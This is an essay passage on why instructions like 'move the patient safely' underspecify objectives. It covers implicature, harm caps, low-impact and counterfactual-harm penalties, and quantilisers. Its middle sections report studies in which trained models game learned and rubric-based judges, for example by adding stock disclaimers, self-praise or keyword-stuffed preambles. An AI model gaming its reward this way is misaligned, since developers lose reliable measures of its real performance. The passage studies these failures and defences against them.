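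### The open slots in "safely"

Even the adjective "safe" has two uses. A safe ladder is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas a safe passenger is unlikely to get hurt. The adverb leaves several more things open. A nurse who hears "move the patient safely" settles all of them without noticing:

| Open question | What the nurse assumes | What the word also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for whom? | The patient, the staff and anyone in the corridor | The patient alone |
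| Safe from what? | Falls, infection, pulled tubes, a bad fright | Falls alone |
| At what risk? | About what a careful colleague would accept | No risk at all, or any risk under some limit |
| Compared with what? | Leaving her where she is, or waiting | The most dangerous way of moving her |
| Manner or result? | Both | Only that she arrives unhurt |

The list of dangers is the hardest to complete in advance. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on AI, gave an example in an essay reprinted in Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995). Someone who designs a program for dealing with acid spills may not think of rain leaking into the building, a power failure, or a bottle with the wrong label. A human expert who meets one of these falls back on common sense, while the program applies the rules its designer wrote even when they don't fit the situation.

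Whether an option is safe can depend on the alternative. An operation that kills two patients in a hundred may be the safe choice if the untreated disease kills half of them within a month, but it is reckless if the patient would probably recover without it in a week. The instruction "do the safe thing" doesn't specify which alternative to compare the operation with, though the surgeon can usually infer it from the patient's notes.

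"Safely" can describe the manner of an action or its result, depending partly on the verb. "She drove safely" can be true even if a lorry hit her at a junction, because it describes how she drove. "She arrived safely" can be true even if she drove drunk and was lucky. "Move the patient safely" can be read either way. If a programmer writes only the result into E, strapping the patient down and sedating her may score very well, since she'll arrive unhurt. If the programmer writes only the manner, as limits on speed and rules for lifting, the system may follow them all and deliver her to a ward that lacks the oxygen supply she needs.

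### Borderline cases

Suppose the nurse and the doctor have settled all these questions. They agree that "safely" concerns the patient's risk of dying during the move, compared with other transfers in the same hospital. A risk of one in ten million is clearly safe, and one in ten clearly isn't. For some risks in between, well-informed people would hesitate, and more facts about the patient wouldn't help them decide. These risks are borderline cases, and "safely" is vague because it has them.

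Vagueness leads to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. If a certain risk is safe, a risk higher by one in ten million seems safe too. But repeating that step a million times would make a risk higher by one in ten count as safe. Some philosophers conclude that there is a sharp line, though nobody can know where it is. Others hold that "this is safe" is true only if it is true wherever the line could reasonably be drawn, and that borderline claims are neither true nor false. Still others hold that truth comes in degrees.

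Whoever writes a yes-or-no condition has to draw a line somewhere, whichever of these views is right. Let E be "the patient is in the new ward by noon, moved at a risk of death below 1 in 10,000". One plan has a 99% chance of getting her there by noon, at a risk of 0.9 in 10,000. Another has a 98% chance, at a risk of one in a million. Both risks are under the limit, so the maximiser picks the first plan for its extra percentage point. A nurse would almost certainly pick the second, since giving up that percentage point cuts the risk of death by a factor of 90. People who try to act safely prefer clearly safe plans to ones that barely meet the limit, especially when they give up little by doing so.

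### How hearers fill the gaps

If the words leave so much out, hearers must be getting it from somewhere else. The best-known account of how they do this is H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which distinguishes what a speaker says from what the speaker implies. In his example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank. The answer is that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The hearer starts to wonder about the friend's honesty, which the speaker never mentioned.

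Grice called such an implied meaning an implicature. Hearers can work it out because they assume that speakers are cooperating, so that each remark suits the accepted purpose of the conversation at that point. He divided this assumption into maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for something the speaker could have meant that would make it cooperative.

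Grice saw talk as one kind of rational cooperation. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. If I need sugar for a cake, I don't expect salt, and while I'm mixing the ingredients I don't expect a good book. He admitted that he had written the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, and that they would need to be broadened to cover talk that directs what others do.

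They are easy to extend to instructions. A doctor who says "move the patient safely" doesn't add "and don't knock over the man on crutches", because the nurse already knows this and saying it would be more than the purpose required. The nurse can therefore infer from the omission that the usual concern for other people still applies. But a maximiser that works from a stated outcome gives the man on crutches zero weight because the instruction doesn't mention him.

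The maxims don't always lead to a single answer. Grice pointed out that the remark about prison, for example, could mean that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are treacherous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature lists this as a frequent problem for theories of this kind, along with three others: the theories predict implicatures that nobody intends, their principles can clash, and speakers frequently have goals other than cooperation.

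Winograd and Flores (1986), in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, give the situation a larger role in determining meaning. Their most famous example is the question whether there is any water in the refrigerator. In the version retold in Meaningness' *purpose of meaning*, the person who asks is told "yes", looks inside, sees none and asks where it is. The other person replies that it's in the cells of the eggplant. According to the site, whether the first answer was true depends on the situation, and is the wrong thing to worry about.

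The person who asked was presumably thirsty. Someone looking for a dry place to store photographic film might have found the answer about the eggplant useful. Winograd and Flores concluded that a good answer has to be relevant to the asker's background and purpose. They made the same point with a question about an imaginary kind of pig. Genetic engineers might one day produce the animal, and we could argue about whether it would still be a pig, but neither point would matter to someone who had asked seriously and for a reason.

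Writing down all the background may be impossible. Winograd and Flores held that people can't make all their implicit beliefs and assumptions explicit, and Winograd's essay illustrates the difficulty with another question from a hospital, "Is the patient eating?" If the doctor is about to examine her, it means "is she eating at this moment?" If she is in hospital for anorexia, it means roughly "has she eaten a minimal amount in the past day?" After surgery, it may mean "has she taken any food by mouth?" A nurse answers correctly without consciously choosing among these. A programmer could replace "eating" with a more exact term, such as "currently dining", and add a rule for when to use it, such as "in a context of immediate action". But then someone has to decide what counts as a context of immediate action, and any rule for that will contain further words that need interpreting.

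John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, liked the refrigerator question and drew a more hopeful conclusion from it. He wanted to defend the tradition that Winograd and Flores were attacking, but he conceded that some of their examples were a problem for existing formal methods (McCarthy, 1986). He thought a proper treatment would need a much more developed logic for conclusions that new information can overturn, and perhaps a formal theory of contexts.

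The regress is a problem for one method, in which programmers write out the meaning of each term by hand. Winograd himself accepted that it does not necessarily affect a system that learns from experience in real situations.

### Don't people manage perfectly well?

One objection is that people already understand such instructions. Nurses move patients safely, and people who ask for water almost always get it. Even young children can understand what a speaker leaves out. According to research listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature*, they understand indirect requests at two and implicatures that depend on relevance by about three. Grice described a school of philosophers who thought that we can know what an expression means without being able to analyse it. If they are right, the lack of an exact definition of "safely" is no reason to think the instruction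 is defective.

The objection is correct about people, but people have two advantages that don't come with the words. One is a shared background. In the same issue of Informatica, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus discuss intelligence-test puzzles that ask you to continue a sequence. Each has more than one possible answer, but most people agree on which is simple and reasonable. The Dreyfuses thought a machine might need human needs, emotions and even a human-like body to share that sense. They were writing about the neural networks of the 1980s. Language models have since acquired a good deal of it from text alone, so the claim about bodies now looks too strong, but it is much harder to dispute that people rely on something shared.

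The other advantage is that people can ask what a word means. Rapaport (2003), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, replied to the argument that no two people could ever understand each other if the meaning of each word depends on everything else a person believes. He answered that people don't need identical meanings, because they can negotiate when they notice a difference. A nurse who isn't sure whether "safely" rules out the stairs can ask the doctor, so the vague word causes only a short delay.

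Asking works because what the nurse does next depends on the reply. Once E is fixed, a probability maximiser gains nothing by finding out what the doctor meant by "safely", because the answer can't change E. It might still ask the doctor where the lift is, since knowing that could make E more likely.

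## Can a measure or a learned judge replace the words?

The builders of a maximiser have to settle what "safely" means before it starts. They can replace the word with something the system can calculate, such as the probability of harm, or train a model to score outcomes against the written instruction.

### A cap on the probability of harm

The simplest formula treats "safely" as a limit. Write H for the event that the system causes harm, and δ for the highest probability of harm that its builders will accept. The rule becomes:

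choose the action a for which P(E | a) is highest, among the actions with P(H | a) ≤ δ.

Suppose a rescuer has three options in the burning building, with invented probabilities:

| Option | P(rescue) | P(harm caused) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Plan B | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Waiting for help | 0.20 | 0.01 |

A cap of 0.5 selects plan A, a cap of 0.10 selects plan B, and a cap of 0.02 selects waiting. No option qualifies under a cap of 0.005. The instruction is "get her out safely" in every case, so the choice depends on the cap, which the word "safely" doesn't specify. Most people looking at the table would probably want plan B and could work backwards to a cap that selects it, but they can't do that for a situation they haven't seen. A cap of 0.10 that suits a fire would be far too lax for moving a patient between wards.

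Builders also have to decide what the cap applies to. If it applies to each step separately, plan A can pass a 10% cap when divided into four steps with an 8.5% risk each, even though its total risk is about 30%.

The mother probably dies if the rescuer waits, but the table gives waiting a very low probability of harm because the fire, not the rescuer, would kill her. If H covered injuries from any cause, waiting would be the most dangerous of the three options. A cap therefore needs a definition of causing harm as well as a number.

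### Low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to manage without a definition of harm. They proposed giving an AI an ordinary goal u, such as filtering spam, and subtracting a penalty for changing the world:

U = u − μR.

R measures the AI's impact and μ sets how much the impact counts. The goal u has an upper bound so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact with an enormous gain.

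Measuring an AI's impact requires a baseline, and "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" uses the world in which the AI was never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, the signal that turns on the AI could pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI has low impact if the world where the signal gets through is much like the world where it is blocked.

The two worlds can never be identical, since even a small disturbance eventually changes the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compared descriptions of the world. One version uses millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete set of values for these facts, then

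R = the largest value of |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)| over all V.

The facts on the list, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, don't need to matter to anyone. The list is long in the hope that an AI couldn't seize power without changing some of those facts. Another version of R measures how much evidence an ideal observer would need, perhaps fifty years later, to tell whether the AI had ever been on.

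At its optimum, this penalty favours plans that leave the world looking as if the machine had never run. That is awkward for a rescue, because the mother's survival is itself a change. Take a simplified R, the largest change in the probability of any recorded fact, and record only whether she gets out and whether the rescuer harms anyone. If the baseline is the same as waiting, the scores are:

- plan A: 0.95 − 0.75μ
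- plan B: 0.90 − 0.70μ
- waiting: 0.20

Plan A ranks first when μ is below 1, and waiting ranks first when μ is above 1. All three options tie when μ is exactly 1, so plan B never ranks above both alternatives, whatever the value of μ.

Armstrong and Levinstein warned about jumps like this. Designers might start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and then lower it gradually. After a million steps in which the AI does nothing, the next step might take μ straight past the safe range and lead to dangerous behaviour. Sometimes there may be no safe range, because the mere news that the AI had acted could affect economic policy or later AI development.

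They got around this by exempting the result people asked for, since people can describe the good they want more easily than all the harm they fear. If we remove the rescue from the recorded facts in the example, the penalty falls only on harm. Plan B then wins for any μ between 0.2 and 17.5, so a suitable μ is much easier to choose.

In one version of the exemption, the AI gives stock-market advice, and its owners announce "the AI's advice was good" if they have grown rich after a year. The penalty then compares worlds where they made that announcement with the AI on to worlds where they made it with the AI off. This is safe only if success without the AI is not too unlikely. Fire crews sometimes rescue people without an AI's help, so a rescue that looked like one of theirs would get a low penalty, while an explosion would get a higher one.

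The penalty doesn't cover whatever is exempted, so if the exemption covers everything in a message, the message can still be dangerous. The AI calculates R from its own probability estimates, and changing how it makes them might change the penalty. Several low-impact AIs could also have a large effect together. R counts changes for the better the same way as changes for the worse, so unless someone exempts it, a neighbour's unexpected recovery adds to the penalty just as his death would.

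### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, count only changes for the worse. They start from a widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. To turn this into a number, they compare how well off she is with how well off she would have been under some default action:

h = the expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)).

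U is the person's own utility, which measures how good each outcome is for her. The expectation averages over what would have happened to the same person under the default, given what did happen. Because the formula leaves out cases in which she is better off, a benefit to one patient can't cancel a harm to another. The system then maximises U − λh, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm.

The paper's main example has two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. A system that maximises recovery scores the two treatments equally.

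But nobody who takes treatment 1 dies because of it. Half of the people killed by treatment 2, or 10% of everyone who takes it, would have recovered untreated. If the default is no treatment and only survival counts, expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1, which doctors would also choose, scores higher for any positive λ.

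A trial can't measure the 0.1 directly, because it can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Estimating it requires a causal model of how the treatment and the disease work, or at least enough information to put an upper limit on the harm. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on what happens and not on what would otherwise have happened, there is some change in the environment that leads a system maximising it to choose needlessly harmful actions. Retraining the system in the new environment doesn't help, and the result also covers rewards learned from human feedback.

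They also applied the formula to a model of the drug aripiprazole, built from trial data. With λ at 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A dose lower than the one that maximised the effect on symptoms could cut expected harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the benefit.

Avoiding harm in this sense also differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an assistant manages an investment for Alice. A risk-averse assistant would rather shrink or cancel the investment than make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. The harm-averse assistant never reduces her expected return.

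The result depends heavily on the default. Waiting causes no harm if the default is to leave the mother in the fire, but it causes an expected harm of at least 0.70 in lost chances of rescue if the default is plan B. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default for judging a medicine and standard clinical practice for judging negligence. Both are sensible, but they come from knowledge of medicine, not from the formula. The formula also takes U as given, so if U covers only the mother, another family's death doesn't count as harm.

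Researchers disagree even about the basic comparison. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a fatal overdose that a colleague was about to give anyway. A simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened shows no harm, because the patient would have died either way. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm differently, and can count an action as harmful even if a different action would have left the person equally well off. Richens and colleagues handle complicated cases with a version of their measure that follows the causal path to the outcome. They object that the rival definition sometimes finds harm where there is none and is too hard to compute for models like their drug example.

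### Years, quality and cost

"As healthy as possible" looks easier to measure, because medicine already has numbers for health. Suppose one treatment gives a patient ten more years at a quality of life of 0.5, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Another gives her eight more years at 0.9. The first treatment gives her more years, but the second gives her more quality-adjusted life years, which are years multiplied by their quality (8 × 0.9 = 7.2, compared with 10 × 0.5 = 5.0).

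The second measure is closer to what most people mean by health, but somebody has to choose the quality scores. If the patient thinks her life under the first treatment would be worth 0.75, that treatment's total is 7.5 and it scores higher. Maximising either measure also causes problems. A system that maximises years lived would keep a permanently unconscious patient on a ventilator for as long as possible. A hospital that maximised quality-adjusted years across all its patients would tend to put someone with a lasting disability scored at 0.5 last, because an extra year for that patient would add half as much to the total as an extra year for someone in full health. If the scores came from questionnaires, a maximiser could also raise the total by getting patients to give happier answers.

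A proxy can do serious damage without extreme search. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm that helps health systems choose patients for extra care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that these care programmes have limited places, so the scores should identify the patients who would benefit most. The algorithm ranked patients by the predicted cost of their future care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

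Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm was good at the task its builders had set, which was to predict costs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that it did this equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill White patients. A more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced the same bias.

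The researchers shared their findings with the manufacturer, which found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they changed the target to a combination of predicted cost and predicted health, with health measured by the number of active chronic conditions a patient would have. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure; Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%. The original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats the researchers' warning that the findings may not apply elsewhere. The manufacturer's check suggests that this algorithm's bias was not confined to that centre.

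People could make the correction because they had direct signs of illness to compare with the scores. It also helped that the algorithm only ranked patients. If a system could act and its objective was to reduce medical need as measured by cost, it could succeed by refusing treatment.

### A judge that reads the sentence

A learned judge does away with the single number chosen in advance. Its builders give a language model the instruction and a description of an outcome, and the model returns a score J for how well the outcome fits. The rule becomes:

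choose the action a for which the expected value of J is highest.

With a learned judge, the code only calls the judge, and the words "get my mother out safely" enter the objective in English. This answers the common argument that machines will be literal-minded because an objective is code and code has no common sense. A current language model would almost certainly give the explosion a very low score, even though nobody had listed explosions as something to avoid. It would probably also mark down the plan that takes the fire crew away from another family, as long as the description mentioned that family.

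The judge will still make some mistakes, and a maximiser picks the plan with the highest score, even if that score is wrong. Suppose the judge wrongly gives full marks to one bad plan in 100,000. A search through a hundred bad plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, while a search through a million will find about ten. If no good plan gets full marks, because every real rescue carries some risk, the maximiser picks one of those ten. The judge is equally accurate in both searches, but its rare mistakes are much more likely to determine the result of the longer one.

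### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in an early generation of language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers were training such models with a reward model, a learned judge that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Human opinions were too expensive to collect at every stage, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the smaller judges and checked the results with the gold model.

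They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the small judge picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training makes the model more likely to produce answers that score well. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small judge's score kept rising.

For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

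R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the judge. The distance d shows how far optimisation has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. More exactly, it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β.

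With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks when the judge picks the best of about 150 answers. If it picks the best of about 24 million, the result is no better than a single answer taken at random. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from values of n up to 1,000 and found that it still held at 60,000. Bigger judges and more training data both raised the gold score.

Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If the judge's score were the true quality plus independent noise, with both following bell curves of equal width, half of any gain in the score would be a real gain in quality. Optimisation would improve the answers less than it appeared to, but it would never make them worse. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must be more damaging than this. The judge may be less reliable about unusual answers, which a strong search produces in large numbers.

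More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, judges of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the divergence from the original model. When K is larger than log M, further optimisation brings no benefit unless there is more data. Doubling the gain means multiplying log M by four. A developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need about a million million, if the formula held that far. The formula fitted the experiments closely, but its derivation assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, which makes it hard for a judge to generalise from one answer to the next.

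### Judges with written criteria

Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A medical rubric might require an answer to name a likely cause and advise seeing a doctor. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. Because the judge's standards are written down, researchers can distinguish between a judge that applies the criteria wrongly and criteria that leave out something important.

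Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria the trained model had only just started to get credit for and counted the cases in which all three panel members disagreed with the judge.

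With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the model was mostly learning to get credit it didn't deserve. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, for something the answer only implied, or for a claim that was merely on the right topic.

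The stronger judge did not fix the other fault. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%, and found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

The rubrics suggest a reason. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should include. Here again, optimisation loses whatever the objective omits. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a model can meet safety criteria of this kind by adding stock disclaimers, so a rubric can reward an answer for looking safe. Their evidence is a correlation, and the panel consists of language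 models that could share the judges' blind spots. However, they found the same growth in wrong credits in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem of unknown blind spots by creating a known one. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The trained model began to exploit the bonus in six of eight set-ups, after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to start sooner when the feature had often appeared in good answers early in training.

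The damage could be large. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with criteria written by doctors, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. After training with a bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1, which was lower than before training.

The same thing can happen without retraining a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an AI system's prompt to raise a judge's score. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and the program ended up adding a meaningless standard preamble full of them to every explanation, which raised the score. The developers had tuned the judge on a small set of examples, where it matched human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set it matched only 51.9%.

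These experiments score written answers, not actions such as carrying someone out of a fire, and the trained models are small by current standards. But the experiments also use much less optimisation than an ideal maximiser would, which makes the size of the effects more worrying.

### Defences

The obvious defence is a better judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the weak judge with the stronger one, the loss of overall quality on a seven-point scale fell from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But better judges cost more, and training needs a huge number of scores.

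Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Rubric Dropout*, where the reliable judge cost 20 times as much as the cheap one. They trained with the cheap judge and occasionally checked the results with the expensive one. On medical questions, the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%, while the expensive judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. The important evidence is that one score fell while the other rose, because a harsh judge could give low scores throughout.

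Their defence is to remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time, while a generally good answer does well whichever criteria remain. Late in training, this raised the scores the expensive judge gave by up to 3 points on the medical questions and 7 on the scientific ones. Dropping similar criteria together worked better still, because otherwise the same trick could keep earning a reward through a near-copy of a missing criterion.

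Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak under ordinary training, and 18.0 or 16.4 points when criteria were dropped, depending on how many. Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separate good answers from bad ones. This did worse than ordinary training, possibly because it gave the most weight to the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

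Other researchers combine several judges, so that a bad answer has to get past more than one of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that defences applied during training don't fix a faulty rubric, and proposes repairing the criteria before training begins. This addresses gaps in the rubric more directly, but it can repair only the gaps that a person or program has found.

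## Does optimising less make the instruction safe?

Some readers of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* think its imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, is less dangerous than the story suggests. The pump lets events take their course and resets time when they fail a test, so it only filters what might have happened anyway and doesn't search for the best possible future. People leave burning buildings with a firefighter or a neighbour far more often than an explosion hurls them out. One commenter therefore argued that the pump would usually produce an ordinary rescue, and that only very improbable wishes are unsafe.

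If that is right, people may not have to list everything they care about. They could build a system that optimises less.

### The pump's arithmetic

Let p(o) be the probability of an outcome o without the pump, and r(o) the probability that the pump resets time if o happens. In any one run, o happens and escapes a reset with probability p(o)(1 − r(o)). After a reset, events run again with the same probabilities, so each outcome gets another chance in the same proportion. However many resets there are, the new probability of o is proportional to

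p(o) × (1 − r(o)).

In the essay's example, the pump resets 99% of the time if a coin lands heads and 1% of the time if it lands tails. The odds start at 1:1, and multiplying by the chance of no reset, 0.99 for tails and 0.01 for heads, makes them 99:1 in favour of tails.

Suppose that in the rescue example the user sets a yes-or-no condition, that the mother is well away from the building within twenty minutes. Suppose also that the probability of an ordinary rescue is 0.2, and the probability of a fatal explosion that throws her far enough is 0.000001. Both outcomes meet the condition, so the pump doesn't change the odds between them, and rescue remains 200,000 times as likely. If the pump resets 99.9% of the time when the condition fails, the probability that she ends up rescued is about 99.6%. The condition doesn't require her to survive, but she very likely does, because people who get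 out of a fire within twenty minutes usually get out alive.

A five-second deadline reverses the result. Suppose an ordinary rescue that fast has a one-in-a-billion chance, while the explosion still has a one-in-a-million chance, making it 1,000 times as likely as the rescue. How often the explosion happens depends on how often the pump resets after a failure. If it resets 99% of the time, the explosion has a chance of only about 1 in 10,000, and the mother almost always stays where she is. At 99.9999%, the chance of an explosion is about 50%, and at 100% it is nearly certain.

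Filtering for a condition with initial probability s can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/s. With the twenty-minute deadline, the pump makes the explosion about five times as likely, though still very unlikely. With the five-second deadline and a reset that never fails, it can multiply the explosion's probability by almost a million. The commenter's rule about improbable wishes follows from this bound. The bound also limits the pump's usefulness, because the pump can't make a rescue that was already fairly likely more than a few times likelier.

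In the story, though, the chance of a reset falls as the mother gets farther away, rather than depending on a yes-or-no condition, and Yudkowsky doesn't specify how steeply it falls. Suppose a rescue leaves her 50 metres away and the explosion throws her 110 metres. If the chance of escaping a reset is proportional to distance, the explosion's odds relative to the twenty-minute rescue rise by a factor of 2.2, and the rescue is still about 91,000 times as likely. If that chance grows tenfold with every 10 metres, the explosion's relative odds rise by a factor of a million, making it five times as likely as the rescue. The pump behaves more like a maximiser as the curve gets steeper.

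Defenders of the essay replied that this calculation uses the wrong probabilities. The 0.2 is an estimate someone might make without knowing where the fire crews are. The pump's result would depend on the physical chances from the moment it starts, and over a few minutes the course of large events may be almost fixed. If no crew is near enough, a rescue may be almost physically impossible, however common rescues are in general. The result would then depend on tiny random disturbances, and a slight local rise in temperature that starts a chain reaction in the gas might be more likely than a fire engine arriving early.

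The commenter answered that small disturbances should affect brains more easily than gas pipes, so the mother might decide to jump. The same disturbances might also corrupt the pump's sensors. If the sensors wrongly report success once in 100 million runs, a false report is ten times as likely as the five-second rescue. Nobody could calculate which of these would happen, and one defender admitted they didn't trust their own reasoning about such improbable events. Another participant thought that if a machine produces bizarre results because it draws from a bizarre distribution, the machine is at fault rather than the wish, which suggests choosing the distribution deliberately.

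### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design that does this, called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal, and she presented it at a workshop in 2016. A quantiliser's builders choose a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The system ranks the actions by how well they meet its objective, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from the base distribution.

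The table applies this to the four plans from the burning building, plus waiting for help. The stated outcome is "she is out", without the later patches, and the base probabilities are invented.

| Plan | P(out) | Base probability | Chosen with q = 0.1 | Chosen with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explosion hurls her out | 0.98 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Someone throws her from a window | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
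| The only fire crew abandons another family | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.899 |
| A firefighter carries her out | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Waiting for help | 0.20 | 0.279 | 0 | 0 |

A maximiser given the same wish would always pick the explosion, but with q at 0.1 the quantiliser picks the firefighter 79% of the time. With q at 0.01, the first three plans fill the top 1%, and the quantiliser usually takes the crew away from the other family. A smaller q makes the quantiliser behave more like a maximiser. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the quantiliser so that plans tied at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

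The main attraction is a bound on harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the step it rests on. If D(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser picks it, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the cost of the action, which can be zero but never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions, and the result is

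expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

With q at 0.01 and a base risk of 0.00001, the risk is at most 0.001. The explosion in the table reaches this limit because it scores higher than everything else.

The builders can use the bound without knowing what c is. It holds for the mother's injuries, the other family and any harm that nobody has thought of, provided that the people behind the base distribution rarely cause it. The builders rely on people's ordinary behaviour to supply what the instruction leaves out. According to MIRI, if they know only that the cost is never negative and that it is low under the base distribution, no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better on the objective.

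Carey compares this with systems that maximise a weighted sum of the objective and similarity to human behaviour. These systems can still choose a single action that people almost never take. If that action happens to cause the hidden harm, there is no limit to the loss.

### What the bound costs and when it fails

In the table, picking from the base distribution gets the mother out with probability 0.71. The quantiliser raises this to 0.90 with q at 0.1 and 0.92 with q at 0.01, while a maximiser reaches 0.98. The quantiliser loses little here because ordinary plans already work well, but it loses much more when success needs an action people rarely take. The bound limits brilliant actions as well as terrible ones, so if only one person in a billion would think of a particular cure, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of picking it.

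The base risk must also be very low. If people cause some harm 1% of the time, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could cause it every time without breaking the bound. MIRI lists a related weakness, that quantilisers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

A quantiliser can also lose benefits that nobody mentioned. Carey divides performance into an explicit part, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit part, which the designer didn't. The quantiliser has a useful guarantee only if the implicit part can't be very good. Suppose some rescuers stop to wake the neighbours, which saves lives but makes their own rescue slightly less likely to succeed. These rescuers partly make up for others who do damage, so the base distribution looks harmless on average. A quantiliser that ranks plans only by the mother's chance of escape drops the rescuers who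 stop and keeps those who do damage. Carey shows that if implicit benefits and losses can both be unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If losses have a limit but benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, never from anything in between.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three simple games with deliberately bad objectives:

- a car had to cross a hill, but its objective rewarded it only for being far to the right, so an optimiser parked on the right-hand slope;
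- a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its objective rewarded leaning forwards, so an optimiser leaned until it fell over;
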